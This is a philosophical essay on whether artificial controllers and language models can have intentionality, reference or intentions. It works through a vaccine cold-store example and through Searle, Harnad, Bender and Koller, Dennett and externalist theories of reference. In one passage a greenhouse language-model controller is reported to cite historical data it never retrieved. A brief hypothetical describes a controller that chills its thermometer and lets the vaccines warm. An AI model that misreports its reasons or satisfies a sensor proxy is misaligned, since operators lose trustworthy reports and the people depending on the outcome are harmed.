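# Can a machine that only takes in and puts out numbers intend outcomes in the world? Intentionality and reference in artificial agents

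## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial agents are machines and programs that respond to signals by issuing commands. They range from thermostats to language models that operate software, and all of them take in and put out numbers. Philosophers of mind ask whether such a system can have states that are about the world outside it, and whether it can intend to bring anything about there. The older part of the debate concerns what makes any thought or word about something. The newer part draws on experiments with neural networks, because researchers can now examine what happens inside a trained system.

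### One cold store, three controllers

Cold rooms are the largest stores in a country's vaccine supply chain, according to WHO's *Cold room temperature mapping studies* (2018). The Public Health Agency of Canada's *National Vaccine Storage and Handling Guidelines* (2026) warn that exposure to temperatures outside the recommended range can make vaccines less potent. Suppose a cold room has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. A controller receives a thermometer reading and sends a power setting to the compressor in the room's cooling system. The controller has no other connection to the room.

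The simplest controller is a fixed feedback loop. An engineer writes a rule once: above 6, run the compressor at full power; below 4, switch it off; in between, leave the setting alone. Industrial versions are more elaborate but similar in kind. Chen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Cold*, define a control policy as a map from the state of the refrigeration system to commands for the compressors. Part of that state is a quantity $x$, the cooling stored in the facility (in kilowatt-hours) beyond what holds every room exactly at its temperature limit. Each minute it changes by a simple rule:

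$$x_{k+1} = \rho x_k + q_k - h_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the cooling the compressors supply, $h_k$ is the heat arriving from outside, and $\rho$ is the fraction of stored cooling that survives one minute. One of their policies keeps the more efficient of two compressors running at full capacity. It runs the other at full capacity if $x$ falls below a threshold or that compressor has not yet completed its minimum running time, and otherwise keeps it off.

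Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with trial and error. The agent tries a setting, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its internal parameters so that later choices bring higher rewards. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a reward for controlling the chillers of an Australian university. The reward is a large negative number until the agent's action meets every hard constraint, and can be positive only after that. For the cold store, the reward might include a heavy penalty for every minute outside the range and a small one for electricity use.

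*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments of this sort, which were run on two commercial buildings according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The agent recommended setpoints (target values), which ordinary controllers then tracked. It handed control back to the building's existing routine when none of its available actions was safe.

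The last version is a language agent: a language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so that its outputs trigger actions. It reads the store's logs as text. Suppose that a line in the log gives the room temperature as 8.7 °C. Software splits the line into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At first, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain, that list carries information about its own token and nothing about the tokens around it. A mechanism called attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, layer after layer, so that the numbers for "8.7" can come to reflect the words "room temperature" before them. From the final list the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

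$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model in two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions over an enormous body of text. In posttraining, developers adjust the parameters further using example conversations and people's rankings of the model's answers.

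Text becomes action through a tool call. The model produces tokens in an agreed format that give the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a compressor command with the value 0.8. An ordinary program reads the call and sends 0.8 to the compressor. The result comes back as more text, which the software again splits into tokens. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) describes a widely used pattern that alternates written reasoning with tool calls and the observations they return.

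Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, built a controller of this kind for a small greenhouse. In one run, the prompt gave a target of 27.34 °C, a current temperature of 27.1 °C and an ambient temperature of 22.6 °C. The model queried a database of earlier measurements, set the heater to about 0.30 of its maximum, left the fan off, and explained that past experiments had used higher settings for larger increases. In another run, the query failed. The model still set the heater to 0.75 and turned the fan on, and it cited historical data it had never retrieved. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of what produced a command.

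Language agents are also the least mature of these controllers. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four had pilot-level evidence, and none reported sustained operational use.

### Intentionality is not the same as intending

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines intentionality as the power of mental states to be about things, properties and states of affairs. The idea entered modern philosophy with Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object": in judgment something is affirmed or denied, in desire something is desired. Brentano also claimed that no physical phenomenon has anything like this. If he was right, a purely physical machine cannot intend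 outcomes, whatever its inputs and outputs are.

The object of a thought need not exist. A person can admire Sherlock Holmes, and a technician at the cold store can worry about a refrigerant leak when there is no leak. Ordinary relations, such as kissing or causing, require both things to exist. Brentano noticed this difference and wondered whether to call intentionality a relation at all.

A mental state has intentionality if it is about something, whether or not it is an intention. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the image of a mind aiming arrows at targets. Believing that the store is too warm, fearing that the vaccines have spoiled and intending to repair the compressor all have intentionality, but only the last is an intention. A machine might therefore have states about the store without intending anything, though it is much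 harder to see how it could intend to cool the store without having any state about it.

Words and diagrams are about things too, but only because people use them to convey their thoughts. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if what it is about does not depend on an interpreter. In Chen and colleagues' model, $x = 0$ means to the engineers that every room sits at its temperature limit. Much of the dispute is about whether a number in a controller could mean anything without them.

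### Reference, content and error

Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing it picks out. The label "Cold Room 2" refers to one room and not to the identical room next door. Content is what a state represents, which is how the world must be for the state to be correct or satisfied. Two log entries can refer to the same room but differ in content if one gives its temperature as 5 °C and the other as 11 °C.

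A state that has content can misrepresent, which means it can be about something and get it wrong. Suppose ice has formed around the thermometer, and it reads 5 °C while the vaccines on the shelves are at 11 °C. The reading is false if it represents the temperature of the shelves, but true if it represents only the temperature at the tip of the probe. A theory of content has to allow for error, which is harder than it sounds. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never be mistaken.

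States also differ in function. A descriptive state, such as a belief, is meant to match the world, while a directive state, such as a desire or an intention, is meant to make the world match it. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and is retold in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Their lists may be identical, but if the detective's list does not match the basket, he should correct the list, whereas the shopper should correct the basket. Sobel and Copp oppose theories that use this contrast to explain the whole difference between belief and desire, so it is safest to treat it as a guide and not as a complete definition.

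In the cold store, the thermometer reading is the obvious candidate for a descriptive state and the setpoint for a directive one. Both could be the number 5, stored on the same memory chip. The difference is how the controller uses them. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, observes that philosophers have concentrated on descriptive content, and asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation at all.

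### Goals and intentions

A goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed and adjusted. If someone leaves the door open and the controller raises the power until the temperature returns to range, its behaviour looks goal-directed by this definition, although researchers have proposed stricter tests.

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, not just a goal, and it guides planning as well as action. A manager who intends to move the stock on Friday has stopped debating whether to do it. She books a van and turns down a meeting that would clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. It also reports disagreement about how these are related. The prevailing view treats intending to act as a mental state and uses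 it to explain the other two, while some of Anscombe's followers deny that intention is a mental state.

Intending an outcome also differs from foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. On this account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally but neither intends nor desires their harm. Similarly, the cold-store manager who runs the compressor all night may foresee a high electricity bill without intending it.

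Plans in software do not obviously involve commitment of this kind. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model that controls the heating and cooling of several zones proposes a plan for the next five steps, but the controller applies only the first action. We can't tell from the plan alone whether this is sensible caution in a changing building or a sign that nothing in the system commits it to the remaining steps.

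### The numbers-only argument

With these terms in place, the case against machine intention takes four lines:

1. The machine's inputs and outputs are only numbers.
2. A system connected to everything else in this way has no states about anything but numbers, or no states about anything at all.
3. To intend an outcome, a system needs a state about that outcome.
4. So the machine intends nothing in the world.

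The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 1 fits all three controllers, at least as engineers describe them. (A physicist would say that the machine receives voltages, and that "8.7" is already someone's description of a voltage.) Premise 3 nearly follows from the definitions, because nothing counts as an intention to keep the vaccines cold unless keeping them cold is its content.

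The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which makes two different claims. The milder one allows the machine to have states with content, but only numerical content. Anyone who defends it has to explain how a circuit can be about the number 8.7, which has no location in space or time, and yet not about the room whose warmth produced the reading. The stronger claim is that the machine's states are about nothing, and that people supply all the meaning. The best-known argument for it is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. Goldstein and Levinstein, who reject this kind of scepticism, fairly describe the worry about text-only models, which is that such a model has an embedding for "rainbow" but has never seen a rainbow.

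Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because pretraining rewarded a language model for predicting tokens, it can only predict tokens. Premise 2 may involve a similar mistake, since "it only emits numbers" can be a true but incomplete description of a system. But the warning does not refute the premise. Its defenders argue from the machine's connection to the world, not its training, and may reply that aboutness depends on that connection.

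Someone who gives up premise 2 can still resist the idea of a machine that intends outcomes in the world, by falling back on either of two weaker claims:

- **The machine's goals concern only its own inputs.** The controller's goal is that the reading stays between 2 and 8, and the vaccines do not come into it. Philosophers call the reading proximal, because it lies at the system's own boundary, and the temperature of the vaccines distal, because it lies further along the causal chain.
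- **Having goals falls short of intending.** Even if the controller has a goal that concerns the vaccines themselves, it lacks something that intention requires, such as commitment to a plan.

These claims are independent. A critic could accept that the controller pursues the outcome of vaccines staying cold but deny that it intends that outcome. Another could grant that it has intentions of a modest kind but hold that they are all about its readings.

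### Why the answer matters

People explain one another mainly by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such explanations work for language models or are only an elaborate metaphor. The answer affects what we should predict. If a language agent really has the goal of keeping the vaccines cold, we would expect it to look for another way to do it when the usual command fails, perhaps by asking a technician to move the stock. If talk of its goal only summarises its past behaviour, we have less reason to expect this.

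The question also matters for responsibility. If a batch spoils, it matters morally whether someone intended it, foresaw it or had no idea. If the controller cannot intend anything, questions about intent can only concern the people who built, installed and supervised it. Those people remain responsible even if the controller can intend outcomes. In their review, Neubauer and colleagues treat the boundary between a model's output and the physical decision as a condition of readiness for use, without taking any position on machine minds.

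The answer also affects whether people can give machines the goals they intend. A hospital wants potent vaccines, but the engineer who designs the reward can compute it only from sensor readings. If a machine's goals can concern only its inputs, a controller that chilled the thermometer and let the shelves warm up would fully achieve its goal, and no further training could give it the hospital's goal. If a machine's goals can concern things beyond its inputs, engineers must find out whether training has produced a goal about the vaccines or about the reading.

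## Whether processing symbols can give them meaning

The numbers-only argument gets much of its appeal from the Chinese Room thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed the thought experiment at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a customer orders a hamburger, gets a burned one and storms out without paying. Such a program can report that he did not eat it, although the story does not include this. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understands the story.

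### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is so many squiggles. People outside hand him two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes some Chinese symbols back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he returns answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still understands no Chinese. In five steps, his argument is this:

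1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The same goes for any other program, because a person could follow its rules without understanding the symbols.
5. So nothing understands a language just because it runs a program.

Searle gave a shorter version in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He argued that programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they specify how to handle symbols by their form alone, while minds have content. Since syntax is not sufficient for semantics (meaning), he concluded that no program is sufficient for a mind. He calls the claim about syntax a simple logical truth. Nobody can read the meaning of a mark off its shape, but logic alone does not settle whether a physical machine must lack states with content if it is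 organised as a program specifies and connected to its surroundings.

People often overstate Searle's conclusion. He holds that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He also allows that an artefact could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. He denies only that a program could be enough for thought by itself. Premise 2 of the numbers-only argument goes further, since it concerns a machine that takes input from a thermometer and controls a compressor.

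### The systems reply and the robot reply

The systems reply is an objection to the move from step 2 to step 3. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not.

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and works outdoors. The entire system is then inside him, and Searle infers that because the man still understands no Chinese, neither does the system. This inference is unsafe, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's liver may weigh a kilogram and a half, but the man does not. Searle also considers a version with two subsystems in one head. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows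 which, but this assumes the point in dispute. He also complains, fairly, that the systems reply merely insists that the system understands. The thought experiment shows that whoever carries out the steps need not understand the symbols, but not that nothing in the arrangement understands them.

His other objection is harder to dismiss. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand too, because we can describe digestion as information processing. A defender of the systems reply has to say how a system that understands differs from a stomach. A natural candidate is a connection to the things the symbols are about.

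In the robot reply to the Chinese room argument, the computer sits inside a robot that has a television camera, arms and legs, and can move about, hammer nails and eat. The computer's symbols for hamburgers would then have regular causal relations to hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares this reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word or state refers to a thing because of the causal connections between them.

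Searle first points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that understanding is not only a matter of handling symbols. He then imagines the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He does not see what is in front of the robot, and he does not intend the movements of its arm. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all.

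Searle's argument is the original form of the numbers-only argument, with Chinese characters in place of digits. A man in a windowless office could do the cold-store controller's job by taking in a slip of paper marked 8.7, looking up a rule and passing out a slip marked 0.8. If he had never heard of the vaccines, he would make the compressor speed up without intending to cool anything. The controller does only what he does, so by Searle's reasoning it intends nothing either.

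The man is clearly ignorant, but it is doubtful that the robot must therefore be ignorant too. Defenders of the robot reply claimed that the whole robot would have states about its surroundings, because of how it and its surroundings affect each other. They did not claim that the man would learn Chinese by handling camera data. If a causal theory of reference is right, one of the robot's states can be about hamburgers even though the man, who is only the component that processes it, doesn't know where it came from.

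Searle also argues that we would credit the robot with a mind because of its behaviour, and that we would lose this reason once we learned that a man following formal rules accounts for everything it does. But this assumes that if rules explain the behaviour, states about the world can't also explain it. We don't usually assume this about people. A complete account of the nerve signals that raised someone's arm would not show that she did not intend to raise it.

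Still, Searle's answer shows that the robot reply is incomplete. Causal connections are everywhere. The compressor's metal housing expands as the room warms, and nobody thinks the housing represents the temperature. Anyone who says a sensor supplies meaning has to explain which causal connections supply it and why.

### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad tries to explain how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. He agrees with Searle that if a system handles symbols by shape alone, they have meaning only for the people who interpret them, like the words in a book. His example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it as a second language would go from one meaningless string to another. Harnad considers this difficult but not impossible, because cryptologists do something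 similar with ancient languages, drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for a learner with no first language and no source of information except the dictionary, and a purely symbolic model of the mind is in that position.

Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. The lowest level consists of "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects produce at the sensory surface. A system can use them to judge whether two inputs are alike, but Harnad says that they no more mean an object than the image in a camera does. The next level consists of "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. He suggested that neural networks could learn to detect these features. A symbol such as "horse" then names a category that the system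 can pick out by its senses, and other symbols can be grounded by defining them in terms of it. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

The dictionary example shows that definitions alone don't give a learner any link from words to things, assuming the learner has nothing else to draw on. Harnad's solution depends on the larger assumption that the ability to discriminate, identify and describe things is enough to fix what a system's symbols mean. He concedes that a model could pass tests of these abilities without capturing subjective meaning.

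His problem applies only to symbol systems, which by his definition have explicit rules for combining symbols and can be systematically interpreted as a whole. He excludes neural networks, and he excludes thermostats because a thermostat behaves in accordance with a rule without representing it anywhere. A similar problem may arise for the lists of numbers inside a trained network. Philosophers call this the vector grounding problem.

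### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the worry to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it, and the intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Form is the observable part of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth. They argue that a system which trains only on form does not have enough information to learn $M$.

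In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has never come across rope or a coconut, so it sends back the sort of praise B used to send. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

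The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This seems right, and more telegrams of the same kind would not obviously change it. The second is that its replies must eventually go wrong, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that the octopus cannot learn general structure from the messages and use it to work out new answers about ropes and bears. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do far better with such requests, which counts against the second claim but not the first. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Julian Michael, 2020) describes the scenarios as illustrative and not diagnostic, so the bear example should not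 be treated as a decisive test.

Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn language. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a label from someone paying attention to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. These findings are good evidence about children, but they do not establish that every possible learner needs the same conditions.

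The three arguments differ on whether adding a thermometer would help. Searle thinks it would make no difference, because the reading would be one more symbol. Harnad thinks sensors can help if the system learns to sort things into categories by what it senses. Bender and Koller allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form together with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs cannot learn what the programs do, but that real code also contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. So only Searle's answer to the robot reply directly supports premise 2 as it applies to the cold store.

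### Whether the machine receives numbers at all

Premise 1 leaves out the voltages that actually travel down the cable from the thermometer. The temperature around the probe physically causes these voltages, and engineers decide which voltages count as which digits.

Searle's later paper extends this observation. He cites Ned Block's example of circuits in which 4 volts and 7 volts serve, by convention, as the two binary digits. Block adds that cats, mice and cheese could do the same job as the circuits. If an object is a computer whenever someone can describe it in zeros and ones, then everything is a computer. By that standard, Searle says, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure.

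Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that syntax is not a physical property like mass, because a physical state counts as a symbol only for someone who treats it as one. Preston separates the two arguments and notes that Searle considered the one about observers more fundamental.

Theories of physical computation offer replies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* begins with the "simple mapping account", which goes back to Hilary Putnam. On this account, a physical system implements a program's step from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ if the system's states can be matched with the program's so that the system always goes from the state matched with $s_1$ to the state matched with $s_2$. This is very permissive. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun from $T$ to $T+1$,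 $T+2$ and $T+3$. If we match $T$ and $T+2$ with 0 and the other two temperatures with 1, the rock computes the sequence 0101, as does a circuit that keeps reversing its own last output.

Stricter accounts exclude the rock:

- A counterfactual account also asks what would have happened in other circumstances. In the evening, a rock at $T$ might not have warmed to $T+1$.
- A causal account requires each state to cause the next. The sun warmed the rock, so its being at $T$ did not cause its being at $T+1$.
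- Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require that knowing the physical state should tell us no more about the rest of the computation than knowing the symbol does. The rock's exact temperature reveals which 0 in the sequence it has reached, and "0" alone does not.

The cold-store controller passes the counterfactual and causal tests. If the voltage from the thermometer had been lower, the circuit would have sent the compressor a different command, even if nobody were watching. The observer supplies only the label that this voltage stands for 8.7 and that 8.7 is a temperature in degrees Celsius. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) likewise distinguishes the claim that a machine's syntax does not determine its meaning from the claim that its syntax depends on an observer, and answers Searle's arguments for the second claim.

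Some philosophers define computation partly in terms of meaning. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties, and that stomachs and hurricanes do not compute because they lack them. He acknowledges that many philosophers have settled on a rival, mechanistic account. If Shagrir is right, the fact that a controller only computes is no reason to deny that its states have content, though that content might still come from its users.

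Searle's later claim that a machine contains symbols only for those who interpret it, if true, weakens the numbers-only argument. It implies that the machine is a physical object that affects the room and is affected by it, rather than something confined to symbols. Someone can still deny that the machine's states are about the room, but they need a reason other than that it receives only numbers.

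### What a brain receives

Premise 2 has a different problem. A brain has no direct contact with vaccines or compressors. It receives impulses along sensory nerves and sends impulses along motor nerves. If we replace "numbers" with "nerve impulses" in the numbers-only argument, it follows that no human has ever intended anything in the world, which is false. So either the corresponding premise about brains is false, and a system whose only inputs and outputs are signals can still have states about the world, or brains differ from machines in some way that the argument leaves out.

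The brain simulator reply, which Searle discusses, closely resembles this parity argument. In it, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story. Proponents argue that anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that she does. Searle responds by imagining a man who operates an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation omits the brain's causal power to produce intentional states. He compares this power to lactation and photosynthesis, since nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk.

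So Searle does name a further difference, a causal power, but he does not say what it consists in and leaves that to empirical research. He also assumes part of the answer when he compares understanding to milk. A simulated cow gives no milk, but a simulated calculation gives a real result, and the dispute is about whether understanding is more like the milk or the result.

Other candidates are more specific:

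- Causal history. A nurse's thoughts about vaccines go back to her dealings with vaccines, or to other people's. An engineer wrote the fixed loop's rule in an afternoon, but real readings from real rooms may have shaped a trained controller.
- Selection. Evolution kept neural mechanisms that helped animals find food and avoid predators. Reinforcement learning keeps parameters that bring reward, which might be a modest equivalent.
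- Bodily coupling. An animal moves, and its movements change what it senses. The controller also changes its own future readings, although it does so through a single power setting.
- Consciousness. Perhaps nothing means anything to a system that has no experience. This would exclude all three controllers if none of them is conscious.

Machines can have the first three to some degree. Consciousness may be different, but it has nothing in particular to do with numbers, and a conscious machine with the same cables would escape the objection. The parity argument establishes that "only numbers go in and out" cannot be the whole reason for denying that a controller has states about the cold store, but it does not establish that any controller has them.

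### Whether all meaning is borrowed

A defender of premise 2 can instead try to distinguish people from machines by saying that human thoughts have original intentionality, while a machine's states have only the intentionality people give them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that anyone has original intentionality.

Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. A genuine quarter puts it into a state he calls Q. Some metal slugs do too, and we call those cases mistakes because the machine's owners want it to detect quarters. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 were struck from US quarter stock, and a standard vending machine cannot tell them from quarters. If the machine is shipped to Panama and the local soft-drink company picks it because it accepts balboas, the same state now means that a balboa is present, and a US quarter counts as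 a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the machine arrived by accident and nobody had yet put it to use, its first response to a balboa would mean nothing.

Most of Dennett's opponents accept all of this for a vending machine but disagree when he applies it to people. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, foresee dangers, bargain with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may go against its builder's wishes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is still only derived because someone designed it to serve a purpose, then ours is derived too, since natural selection designed us to preserve our genes. He concludes that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, and that where their function is unclear, there is no deeper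 fact about what they mean.

One objection is that not all meaning can be derived from something else that already has meaning. The words in a logbook get their meaning from an engineer's thoughts. If her thoughts got theirs from something else with meaning, and so on without end, nothing would have had any meaning to pass on. Dennett answers that the chain ends in natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. But natural selection, unlike the engineer, interprets nothing, so if it gave our thoughts their content, that content depends on no interpreter and counts as original, even though it has a history. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims that Dennett seems to want to establish, and argues that his discussion establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of the four are that humans have only derived intentionality and that there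 is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. These two claims are also hard to reconcile, since the first relies on the distinction that the second rejects.

Dennett may still be right that function sometimes leaves content unsettled, and his example also applies to the cold store. If the hospital sells its fixed-loop controller to a florist, the readings are now about a room full of flowers, because that is how the florist uses them. A controller that has learned from years of experience is harder to classify. It may have internal states that no engineer designed and no user knows about, so no one can give them a meaning. If those states are about anything, their content is not derived the way a logbook's is.

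Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett criticises, accepted something close to this. He thought that people could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it when it was first built. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that nothing marks the end of an animal's training. Many neural networks do have a fairly clear end to training, when developers stop adjusting the parameters and put the system to work.

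## Reference inherited from human language

People constantly refer to things they could not pick out from a row of objects, and causal theories of reference explain how. The word "coconut" in the messages of the octopus on the telegraph cable may therefore refer to coconuts, even though the octopus could not pick one out. Some philosophers think the same explanation covers language models. If so, a language agent that writes "the vaccines are too warm" has produced words about vaccines, although it has only ever received tokens. The explanation does not apply to the fixed loop or the reinforcement learner, which use no words.

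### Baptisms, chains and experts

An older account held that a name refers by way of descriptions. In Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a list that includes teaching Alexander the Great and writing the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Saul Kripke attacked this account in *Naming and Necessity*. Some people believe only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. He didn't, but they still refer to Einstein when they use his name. Others know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many men, but they still refer to Cicero.

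Kripke suggested that a name begins with a baptism, when someone gives it to a particular person or thing. Other people learn the name and pass it on, forming a chain of speakers. Someone who uses a person's name centuries later still refers to the person originally given it, even if most of what she believes about him is false. Kripke added that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears of Napoleon and gives the name "Napoleon" to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain. Whether a language model can refer without this intention is the main point in dispute.

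Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words such as "water". He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound that people cannot easily tell apart from H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Her word still referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities used the word for. Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", his statement is false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because he relies on experts to say which trees are beeches.

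These theories are called externalist, because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

### Strings with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They describe a logic student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though Gödel fits the only substantive thing Luke believes. Luke's "Peano" still refers to Peano because the word's history leads back to him. At a picnic, some ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, but their marks don't refer to anyone because they have no such history.

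Now suppose that a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces the same false claim. The argument that its word "Peano" may refer to Peano goes like this:

1. A word refers because a causal history links its use in a speech community to its referent. The speaker needs no contact with the referent, no ability to recognise it and no substantive true beliefs about it.
2. The strings a language model trains on come from a speech community and have histories of this kind.
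3. If the model's use of a word continues such a history in the right way, the word refers when the model produces it.
4. So a model's words may refer, even though it receives only strings.

The conclusion is cautious because Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do continue these histories in the right way. They think a model's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence, though not decisive, that it belongs to the speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. Unlike a language model, Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, but his case does show that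 a text-only connection doesn't prevent reference.

Bender and Koller may be right that a system cannot learn what words mean from form alone, but a word's history can settle what it refers to even when whoever uses it doesn't know that history. Luke, for example, doesn't know the history of "Peano" and would be wrong about it if asked.

### Whether a history is enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that causal histories contain too many things to settle a referent by themselves. On his view, an explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O is always an explanation of why it refers to H₂O rather than some alternative. The word's history can explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since nobody on Earth has come across XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because everyone who has dealt with H₂O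 has also dealt with oxygen, so the word's history leads back to both.

An externalist might argue that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who reserve the word "water" for pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag replies that chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of drinking water. Even at work, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one running an isotope-sensitive study will not. So the externalist must explain how ordinary speakers defer to just the right uses, without mentioning anyone's beliefs or intentions.

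Ostertag is right that causal contact alone is too indiscriminate to fix reference. But his oxygen example concerns how "water" acquired its referent, which a language model does not have to establish. If human intentions and practices have already settled that the word refers to H₂O, a model could inherit that referent. Ostertag raises a greater difficulty for Mandelkern and Linzen when he points out that Kripke required an intention at every link in the chain, not just at the start. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not depend on deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

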